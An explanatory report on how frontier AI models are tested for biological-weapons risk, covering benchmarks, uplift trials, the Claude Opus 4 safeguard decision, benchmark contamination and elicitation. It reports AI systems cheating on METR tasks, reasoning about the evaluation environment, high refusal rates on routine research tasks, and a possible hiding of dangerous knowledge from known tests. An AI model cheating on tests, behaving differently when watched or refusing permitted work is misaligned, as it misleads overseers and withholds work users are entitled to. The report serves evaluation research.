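# Why biosecurity test scores for frontier AI models are disputed, and what independent auditing would require

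## What biosecurity scores are and how they are used

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models before release to learn whether they could help someone cause biological harm. These tests are called biosecurity evaluations. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in writing. With extra software, they can also search the web, write code and work through long tasks. The developer compares the test results with its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. It then publishes at least some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

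Testing AI models for danger in biology is hard because so much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help an attacker as well as a vaccine researcher. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give a would-be attacker the model and see what happens. Every biosecurity score is therefore an indirect measure of the danger, and much of the dispute is about how good a measure each one is.

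### Four kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the major AI developers work together on safety, divides biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies with people. It classes agentic tasks, in which a model works on a computer, as benchmarks, but these tasks differ enough from exam questions to count as a fourth kind.

A benchmark in the ordinary sense is a fixed set of questions, scored the same way for every model. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let anyone compare models from different companies and years, which is probably why developers rely on them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80%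 of Google DeepMind's.

In an agentic task, the model must complete a series of steps using tools such as search and bioinformatics programs. The software that gives it those tools is called the harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes two such tasks, developed with the consulting firm Deloitte, the company Signature Science and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. To succeed, the model had to complete every subtask of a long virology planning problem. Newer tests resemble laboratory work more closely. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights one that measures how much of a simulated lab workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins.

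In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker in long conversations with the model and then write down what worried them. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing Claude Opus 4 this way, using both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. Anthropic set no numerical pass mark and asked for a written judgement. The method is good at finding unexpected problems, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that the exercise usually stops once harmful text appears, and that red-team reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could have managed with a search engine.

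Uplift trials supply that comparison by giving two groups the same task but only one of them the model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. In March 2026, a larger collaboration between Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley compared novices who had several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this trial as a representative case. Both trials were on paper, but Active Site ran one in a real laboratory in 2025. Homeland Security News Wire lists a later analysis of that trial's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND.

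Uplift trials come nearest to the question people care about, but they are slow and expensive, and their results do not add up easily. Amazon researchers complain in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that studies disagree on who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack to test and how to score a plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

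### The three benchmarks most often cited

Ho and Berg found that three publicly described benchmarks turned up most often in system cards.

| Benchmark | Maker | Subject | Are the questions public? | How a model earns a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio, with the Center for AI Safety | Troubleshooting practical virology experiments, often from an image | No; developers get them through the Frontier Model Forum | In the strictest version, by selecting every correct statement and no wrong one |
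| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | General skills for biology research | Yes | By choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | A consortium led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Knowledge close to hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Yes | By choosing the right one of four answers |

Biosecurity specialists quote VCT more readily than other tests because of how its makers built it. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them blind, and SecureBio removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio also kept out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

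What a score means depends on the scoring rule. If a VCT question lists five statements and the model must correctly judge whether each one is true, blind guessing succeeds about 3% of the time (1 in 32), compared with 25% on a four-choice WMDP question. A score of 22% is therefore far above chance on VCT but no better than chance on WMDP. The requirement to get every statement right also helps explain why expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties.

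Question sets also vary. The virology test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has 350 unpublished SecureBio questions, while VCT has 322, but OpenAI still compares the result with the 22.1% figure.

Developers use four parts of LAB-Bench, which was not designed to measure danger: interpreting figures (FigQA), understanding protocols (ProtocolQA), handling DNA sequences (SeqQA) and planning molecular cloning (CloningScenarios). Ho and Berg note that LAB-Bench's makers wrote the ProtocolQA questions by planting errors in published protocols, and they doubt that such errors resemble the ones people make in the lab. OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by rewriting 108 of its questions so that the model must write a short answer instead of choosing from options, and had 19 scientists with PhDs attempt them. GPT-5.5 and the earlier OpenAI models it was compared with all scored below the scientists'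 consensus score of 54%.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge that was designed not to spread that knowledge. Its questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions, including 1,273 on biology. The benchmark was also meant to give researchers a target for "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues say that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model that scores high may still be unable to put that knowledge together into a working sequence of steps.

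By June 2025, Ho and Berg had judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, with models scoring too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published at the end of October 2026, still includes two older tests, the open-ended ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test.

### From score to safeguards: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of test results leading to a decision. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a CBRN weapon.

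Anthropic's staff tested several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), including helpful-only ones. An internal group, the Frontier Red Team, compiled the scores of all the checkpoints in a report, which a second internal group criticised. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy then made the decision. The public card mostly gives results for the final model, so readers did not see quite the same numbers as the people who decided.

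| Evidence | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | The expert average, 22.1% | Above it |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Expert level on more than 80% (27 questions) | 17 questions |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts each |
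| Expert red-teaming | No number | More risk at some steps, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× |

No single threshold decided whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It scored above the VCT threshold, but this made little difference because the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had too, and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2. In the uplift trial, people without the model averaged 25% on the rubric and people with it averaged 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was within Anthropic's acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. That seems fair given the size of the groups. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and at the far ends of those margins the ratio could be anything from about 1.3 to about 6.3.

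Anthropic's policy requires the higher safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not established that the model is sufficiently far below it, so a near miss was enough. Anthropic announced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It described the step as precautionary and reversible. Claude Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70×, stayed at ASL-2.

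*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two sets of measures Anthropic adopted under ASL-3. The first makes the model harder to misuse. Separate programs called classifiers monitor what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The second set makes the model harder to steal. It includes more than 100 security controls, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model.

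### Where the leading models stand

OpenAI uses a different scale in its Preparedness Framework policy. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and "Critical" is the level above. When OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition and was acting as a precaution. It has kept later flagships at High, including GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026, are also at High, according to the system card as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. He doubts that they belong at Critical but is not sure.

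Anthropic now uses two chemical and biological levels. CB-1 covers meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It had reached the same verdict on the earlier Mythos 5, calling it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with lighter biology safeguards in the Mythos version, which is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

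OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds describe similar people getting similar help, but each company writes its own definitions and can revise them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. At least for the top models, the open question has shifted from whether they could help a beginner to whether they could help an expert.

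### Who runs the test

A score can come from the developer's own staff, from an outside group that the developer has given access, or from an outside group that tests released models and decides for itself what to publish. The group that produces a score may not have written the test. SecureBio wrote VCT, for example, but the Claude Opus 4 score on it comes from Anthropic.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench is an entirely in-house test. OpenAI commissioned scientists to write three questions for each of 52 laboratory procedures, recruited 12 PhD experts to set a human baseline, ran its models and published the result. The same GPT-5.5 card also covers two outside assessments. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one checkpoint close to the launch version and another with reduced refusals.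 The card gives OpenAI's summary of the findings from both.

Outside testers sometimes publish their own results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came out on 2 December, about two weeks after the model. SecureBio had received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. The most important was that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous task. Previous pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. On VCT, the early version scored about 61%, counting only the questions it answered. Unlike a published score, SecureBio's exchange with OpenAI changed the model before the public had it, but it depended on OpenAI giving SecureBio access.

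Outside groups can test a model after release without an invitation from its developer. SecureBio runs a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, with identical settings for every model. It also repeats one test, BioTIER, on a schedule. BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts, some hazardous and some benign, that shows which ones a model refuses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the test is repeated because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%, a change that a system card would not show because it records only launch-day results.

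### Two opposite suspicions

Developers produce most of the scores, so people who distrust the scores tend to distrust the developers. Ho and Berg write that a company may test too lightly, or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. They would put more trust in outside testers, but note that these testers often lack access to the newest models before release. Others suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate the risk, because a model that might help build a weapon sounds powerful and a company that warns about it gets press coverage and a hearing from lawmakers.

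Anthropic's decisions about when to apply ASL-3 can be read as exaggerating the risk or as understating it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 after an uplift result that was within its own acceptable limit, which could suggest exaggeration. But it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 even though the model had already beaten the experts on VCT, which could suggest understatement.

The Claude Opus 4 record doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic was set on either avoiding delay or raising alarm. It could have avoided delay by treating 2.53× as a pass. If it wanted to raise alarm, it had little reason to publish that its model reached expert level on only 17 of 33 weapons questions, or that everyone in the uplift trial made critical mistakes. Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to build a bioweapon, but they still considered the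 precaution largely justified. Their judgement applies to the company that had published the most. At the time, they could find nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether those companies had run such tests.

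## Contamination and how it can be detected

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers train language models on so much text. A model trained on a question can answer it from memory, so its score may be a poor measure of how it would handle a new problem of the same kind. In a biosecurity evaluation, contamination would usually make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is.

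The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks contamination by severity. At the mild end, the model has seen text on the same topic or from the same source as the test. At the severe end, it has seen the questions with their answers. The mild kinds are the hardest to detect and to distinguish from ordinary learning.

### How test material reaches a model

Public tests such as LAB-Bench and WMDP are the most exposed to contamination, because anyone can download them, and programs that collect web pages for training can too. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new tests quickly spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes it hard for a developer to keep every copy out of the training data. Research papers also spread test questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) prints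 several WMDP questions with their answers, and academic papers made up about 23% of the text in the last stage of training for that study's own models.

A reworded copy of a test question in the training data makes a model's score misleading, just as an exact copy does, because the model has in effect already seen the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions can preserve a problem in other words. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. Searches for matching text can miss such copies.

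It is less clear whether training on the papers behind a question counts as contamination. Test writers in biology often start from published work. The question writers for *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, were given papers, figures and tables to work from. Their questions may be new, but a model may well have trained on the papers. Angulo and colleagues treat earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

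By that rule, learning virology from papers counts as ordinary learning when the test measures virology knowledge. An attacker gets the same help whether the model remembers a fact or works it out. ProtocolQA is a more doubtful case. Its questions contain errors planted in published protocols, and a model that remembers the correct version can spot the error without troubleshooting. Ho and Berg add that an attacker could also look up the correct version.

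Developers may also train on questions that resemble a test, either to raise the score or to build a better laboratory assistant. The higher score is accurate, and concern about it is justified, if the training makes the model better at new laboratory problems, but the score is inflated if the model only gets better at the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked how much format matters by training two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from a general exam, after filtering out biology research terms. Scores on the harder WMDP biology questions rose by only about 2 percentage points. The models had already seen many similar exercises, so the gain might be larger for a model that had not.

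A developer can obtain test questions even if they were never posted online. The most capable models usually run on their developers' own servers, so outside evaluators have to send their questions there. The developer's logs may then contain the questions, and the developer could train a later model on those logs, by accident or deliberately. There seems to be no public case of this with a biosecurity test. The risk is greater when a developer runs the test itself, as Anthropic did with VCT, because it then also needs a way to grade the answers.

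A model with tools can also find answers during the test, which affects its score in the same way as having them in its training data. The best-documented examples come from outside biology. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that the result depended on how those runs were counted. If METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the model could handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours. If it counted them as successes, the figure passed 270 hours. Biological tests that give a model web search similarly need to distinguish looking up a method, which may be part of the skill being tested, from looking up the answer key, which never is.

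### Right answers without the knowledge

A model can also pick the right option without having seen the question before or having the knowledge it was meant to test. This is shortcut answering, and it comes from the way people write multiple-choice questions. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others.

O'Brien and colleagues tested WMDP's 1,273 biology questions for shortcuts by showing three openly available models only the four answer options, without the questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the correct option for 405 questions (32%), compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. Simply choosing the longest option every time scored 46%.

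Contamination is unlikely to explain these results. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three models, and its reported training cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

O'Brien and colleagues then set aside the 405 questions. One of their own models scored 53% on the full set but 43% on the remaining 868, so the shortcut questions had added about 10 points. Some of those points probably reflect knowledge of biology, because someone who knows the subject can sometimes see that only one of four statements is true, whatever the question was. The paper's other results support this reading, since removing biology-related text from the training data should have made little difference if test-taking tricks alone explained the high score on the shortcut questions. Instead, that score fell from 73% to 49%, while the score on the rest fell from 43% to 35%.

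Keeping questions private helps against contamination but not against shortcuts, because a private question with a telltale long answer is as easy to game as a public one. To remove shortcuts, test writers have to change the question or the scoring, as OpenAI did with its short-answer version of ProtocolQA. O'Brien and colleagues built a version of WMDP that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice.

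### Checks on the training data

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that test makers put in every file of a test. A developer can search its training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. An outsider can prompt the finished model to see whether it produces the code. If it does, the model has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. BIG-bench, a large collection of general tests, uses such a code, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

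*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries fail if developers ignore them or want the test in their data. They also fail if someone copies a question into a forum post without the canary. So although finding a canary is strong evidence of contamination, failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is clean.

Watermarking builds the marker into the wording of the test questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) rephrased questions so that the choice of words carried a faint statistical pattern, then trained small models on them and looked for traces of that pattern. Existing models scored about as well on the rephrased version of one science test as on the original. Rewording a virology test would need more care, because a small change in wording can change which answer is correct, so experts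 would have to review every question again.

A developer can also search its training data for the test questions. It cuts each question into overlapping runs of words and flags the question if any run appears in the training text. It can then drop the flagged questions and see whether the score changes. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that OpenAI looked for runs of 13 units of text for GPT-3 and 40 for GPT-4. On one general reasoning test, OpenAI found matches for about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 questions. This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations, and an auditor can run it for a closed model only if the developer gives access to the training data.

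Outsiders have tried to detect contamination with statistics. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, as a model that has memorised the test file tends to do. The researchers tried this on five open models and eight public tests and found only one sign of contamination. The method would probably have detected a test that appeared in the training data more than 2 to 10 times, but it could have missed a single copy. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide.

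### Checks on the answers

Other checks compare how a model does on the original questions with how it does on new ones. The simplest is to reword a question without changing its meaning. A model that understands the subject should do about as well on both versions, while one that has memorised the wording should do worse on the reworded version.

*ConStat* (2024) extends this idea to find out what a model has memorised. If the score falls when only the wording changes, the model has memorised the exact wording. If the score holds after rewording but falls on new questions of the same type, the model has learned those particular questions. If it falls only on a different test of the same skill, the model may have learned the style of one test. The method compares each drop with the drop in other models, because the new questions may just be harder. Two of Microsoft's Phi models did suspiciously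 well on a popular test of school mathematics, with an effect of more than 15%, but *ConStat* cautions that results of the third kind, like this one, need careful interpretation.

LABBench2 shows why the comparison with other models matters. Models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the original LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues deliberately made the new version harder by requiring models to write their own answers and, in some tasks, to find the right paper or read a sequence from a file. They attribute the drop to these changes, but the scores alone cannot show whether contamination of the older test also contributed.

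For biosecurity tests, the most practical check is a holdout set, which is a set of questions that the test maker keeps private. The evaluator runs the model on both the shared and the private questions. A much higher score on the shared questions suggests that the model has already seen them or very similar ones.

### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published the rules it follows to protect its tests. It keeps a holdout set for its evaluations that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly checks whether models do better on the other questions than on the holdout set. It also puts canary strings in its tests and looks for leaked questions. Companies may not train on any part of the tests.

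Two further rules limit what a developer can learn from being tested. When SecureBio runs a private test, it does not give the developer the solutions or scoring information, so the developer has no answer key even if the questions stay in its logs. SecureBio also reports only overall results, so that the developer can't tell which questions the model got wrong and train it on those.

The contract bans companies from training on the test questions, but SecureBio cannot inspect their training data to check that they comply. The holdout gives the ban some force, because a company that broke it would risk scoring visibly higher on the shared questions than on the held-out ones. The holdout becomes less reliable with use, however, because its questions pass through the developer's servers each time SecureBio runs it on a closed model. SecureBio would have to replace the questions from time to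 time, or run the model somewhere the developer could not record them.

SecureBio's rule on withheld answers also covers only the tests it runs itself, and some developers run VCT on their own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses only the text questions and gives the size of the full test as 279, of which 172 need images. SecureBio's count is 322, of which 221 include an image. A holdout alone can't explain the difference, because Beam's version has more text-only questions (107) than SecureBio's (101). The two evidently used different versions or counted differently. To compare shared and private questions, an outsider would first need to know exactly which questions each developer had.

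### How large a holdout has to be

Suppose a model scores 60% on 300 shared questions and 50% on 100 private ones. The gap of 10 percentage points could be a sign of contamination, but it could also arise because the private questions happen to be unusually hard. How likely this is depends on the number of questions.

The usual calculation multiplies the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones and divides by the number of questions. That gives 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 300 = 0.0008 for the shared set and 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0025 for the private set. The sum is 0.0033, and its square root is about 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points on either side of the gap.

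| Shared questions (60% right) | Private questions (50% right) | 95% interval for the 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | About −1 to 21 points |
| 3,000 | 100 | About 0 to 20 points |
| 300 | 400 | About 3 to 17 points |

With 100 private questions, the result is compatible with anything from no contamination to a very large effect. Adding thousands of shared questions barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the small private set. With 400 private questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

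Four hundred questions is a lot for this field, more than the whole of VCT contains. World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge, has 96 questions, so a holdout taken from it could reveal only a very large gap.

Running the same questions again does not show how much a score would vary on new ones. SecureBio gives a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a VCT score of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, based on at least ten runs. That margin is so narrow that it almost certainly reflects only the variation between runs on the same questions. The score could plausibly differ by about 5 points in either direction on a new set of 322 questions, and a holdout comparison has to allow for that larger uncertainty.

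Even a gap too large to be chance does not prove contamination, because the private questions may be harder. The test maker can reduce this risk by choosing the holdout at random before anyone runs the test. It can also estimate the difference in difficulty by testing models that finished training before the test existed. If one of those models scored 45% on the shared questions and 38% on the private ones, difficulty would account for 7 points of the original 10-point gap, leaving 3 to explain.

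### How strong is the accusation?

There is good evidence of contamination in general-purpose tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites an audit that found that, for Meta's Llama 2, more than 16% of MMLU was significantly contaminated. MMLU is a broad exam whose 57 subjects include virology. *PaCoST* (2024) reports a statistical test of open models on six widely used benchmarks, which flagged each benchmark for at least one model. However, these findings mostly cover public tests and older models, and a flagged benchmark is a reason to suspect a score but doesn't show how far the score is wrong.

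There is much less evidence about contamination of biosecurity tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, gives only a general warning that contamination can inflate apparent ability. There appears to be no published measurement of contamination for VCT, LAB-Bench or WMDP, although developers may have made unreleased checks. Contamination is quite likely for LAB-Bench and WMDP because both are public. It is possible for VCT, but would require a leak, a broken agreement or careless handling of logs.

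Contamination is also unlikely to explain the whole rise in biology scores. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes record scores on three of its four knowledge tests, including a rise of about nine points over GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, where the model must write its own answers. SecureBio's biologists also found that the model gave experts real help in open-ended conversations, which have no answer key to memorise. A leak of one test would not produce all of these results. But SecureBio wrote all four tests and ran them through the same company's systems, so the tests are not fully independent. The public summary gives no separate scores for holdout questions, which would be the most direct evidence for or against contamination.

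Most developers and evaluators leave the question of contamination open. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine how 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside test reports described the first capability score they presented. Only 5% of the documents fully described how the test was protected against direct contamination, though this figure is rough because the coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues suggest that whoever publishes a score should state what they did about each route of contamination and write "unknown" where they cannot tell. Outsiders will often have to write "unknown" for the training data of a closed model.

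The accusation of contamination is also hard to reconcile with the belief that companies hide danger. A developer that secretly trained on VCT would raise its own model's danger rating, which would add pressure to strengthen safeguards and delay release. Contamination fits better with the suspicion that companies exaggerate, and the motive is stronger for some tests than others. LAB-Bench measures skills that paying researchers want, so a high score on it also helps sell the model.

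A developer could hide a model's dangerous knowledge by training it to refuse or forget the questions in a known test while leaving it able to answer similar ones. This is a practical concern for WMDP because unlearning researchers use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower score does not show that the knowledge is gone. A large enough holdout could expose this as well, since the model would do better on the private questions than on the shared ones.

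## How elicitation choices change a score

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because they elicited its answers differently. Poor elicitation lowers a score, while contamination tends to inflate it. When a company is deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

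### Why weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe

A tester learns more from a model's success than from its failure. Solving a new virology problem shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have worded the request badly, stopped the run too early or left out a program the model needed. An attacker with the same model can spend months looking for a better setup than the tester's.

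In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its results are a "lower bound", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software might bring out more capability. But to place a model below a capability threshold, a company needs something closer to an upper bound, because it has to believe that the model would fail even with good elicitation.

Elicitation choices matter more when a model scores close to a threshold. OpenAI uses three tests to judge whether a model is "Critical" in biology, its highest level, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell short on all of them. In one, the model designs DNA sequences that have to beat those from a free program. It won 13.7% of the time, and the threshold is 90%. In another, it identifies which proteins bind to a target, and it scored 7.6% against a threshold of 30%. Better elicitation is unlikely to close gaps of that size. In the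 third, the model predicts how well variants of a gene-therapy vector will package. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, and the threshold is 0.600. Better elicitation could plausibly close that gap.

Strong elicitation can mislead in the other direction. A beginner using an ordinary chat product gets less help than a specialist with a helpful-only model, unlimited thinking time and bioinformatics programs. People who suspect companies of exaggerating can fairly object if one presents the specialist's result as what the public will get. The specialist's result still matters, because it indicates what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model.

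Even careful elicitation has limits, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

### Which version of the model

The choice of checkpoint can raise or lower a score. Further training usually makes a model more capable, but safety training late in development adds refusals, which lower the score if the tester counts them as wrong answers. Outside testers often work on a checkpoint that the developer never releases to the public. For example, OpenAI said that the two versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model".

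A model's name doesn't always show which version a score describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced a second version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name. ChatGPT moved to the August version, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July one.

Content filters and the model's own refusals are both safeguards that lower a score. A content filter is a separate program that can block a request before the model sees it. The refusals come from the model's training and remain when the developer switches the filter off.

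Wintermute et al. (2026) measured how often the two layers cause refusals. Their test, BioSecBench-Refusal, has 61 routine research tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Filters were the most common cause of refusals.

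LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports how often tasks were blocked or refused when GPT-5.5 was tested in one harness and the tasks were presented as part of a biosecurity evaluation. A filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could decide whether to do them, and the model refused another 20%. A tester who counted both as failures could not have recorded a score above 40% in that setup, whatever the model knew.

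Scores in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* changed from day to day, which suggests that companies adjust their filters often. A score measured with the filters on can therefore go out of date quickly.

To measure a model's underlying ability, testers want the filters off and, ideally, a helpful-only version of the model. Switching off the filters was not enough with GPT-5.5. Three biologists talked with the two checkpoints for about 22 hours, but the model refused so much in two of the biologists' fields that SecureBio found it hard to establish the limits of the model's knowledge. CAISI, which had a checkpoint with reduced refusals, found no broad increase in security-relevant biological ability over a helpful-only version of the older GPT-5.

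A test of how well safeguards work must leave them in place. SecureBio ran such a test with BioTIER after the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Because each kind of test needs a different version of the model, SecureBio asks developers for one as close as possible to the public release and another without filters or safety training.

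### Thinking time, tools and repeated attempts

Reasoning effort is the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, and more effort usually raises the score. On GeneBench-Pro, a biology benchmark, OpenAI reports 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort level and 31.5% with Pro mode on.

Extra computing can raise a model's score. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing in parallel. It scored 39.3% on a biochemistry test, compared with 32.3% for the standard version. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the standard version fell below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%, or 49 correct answers, one more than the baseline requires.

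Extra computing doesn't always raise a score. On the protein-binding test, standard GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, while the Pro setting, which uses more computing, scored zero. On the DNA-design test, Pro scored 16.5%, compared with 13.8% for standard GPT-5.5 and 13.7% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so the setting changed the score more than a new generation of the model did.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI began publishing a curve of scores at different effort levels, with estimates of the time and cost. This is more useful than a single figure because readers can see whether the score was still rising at the highest setting. If it was, a user with more money or time might get a better result.

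Tools such as web search, a programming language and biology software also tend to raise scores, especially on tasks that involve long sequences or calculations, but they can lower a score if the model uses them badly. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a set of computer-based biology tasks, the model reasoned well but sometimes submitted a program with the wrong indentation. A person working with the model could fix that mistake in seconds, so such failures are weak evidence about the danger the model poses.

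The harness determines how the model uses its tools, how much of its earlier work it can still see and whether it gets a chance to correct errors. Its effect can be very large on long tasks. noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an example from outside biology. ARC Prize, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar game-like environments, recorded 63% for GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 99% in another. People can also build a better harness after a model's release, so the model can become more capable in practice without further training.

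Developers usually know best how to run their own models, and outside testers may get a lower score without their advice. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the Codex harness. It also gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

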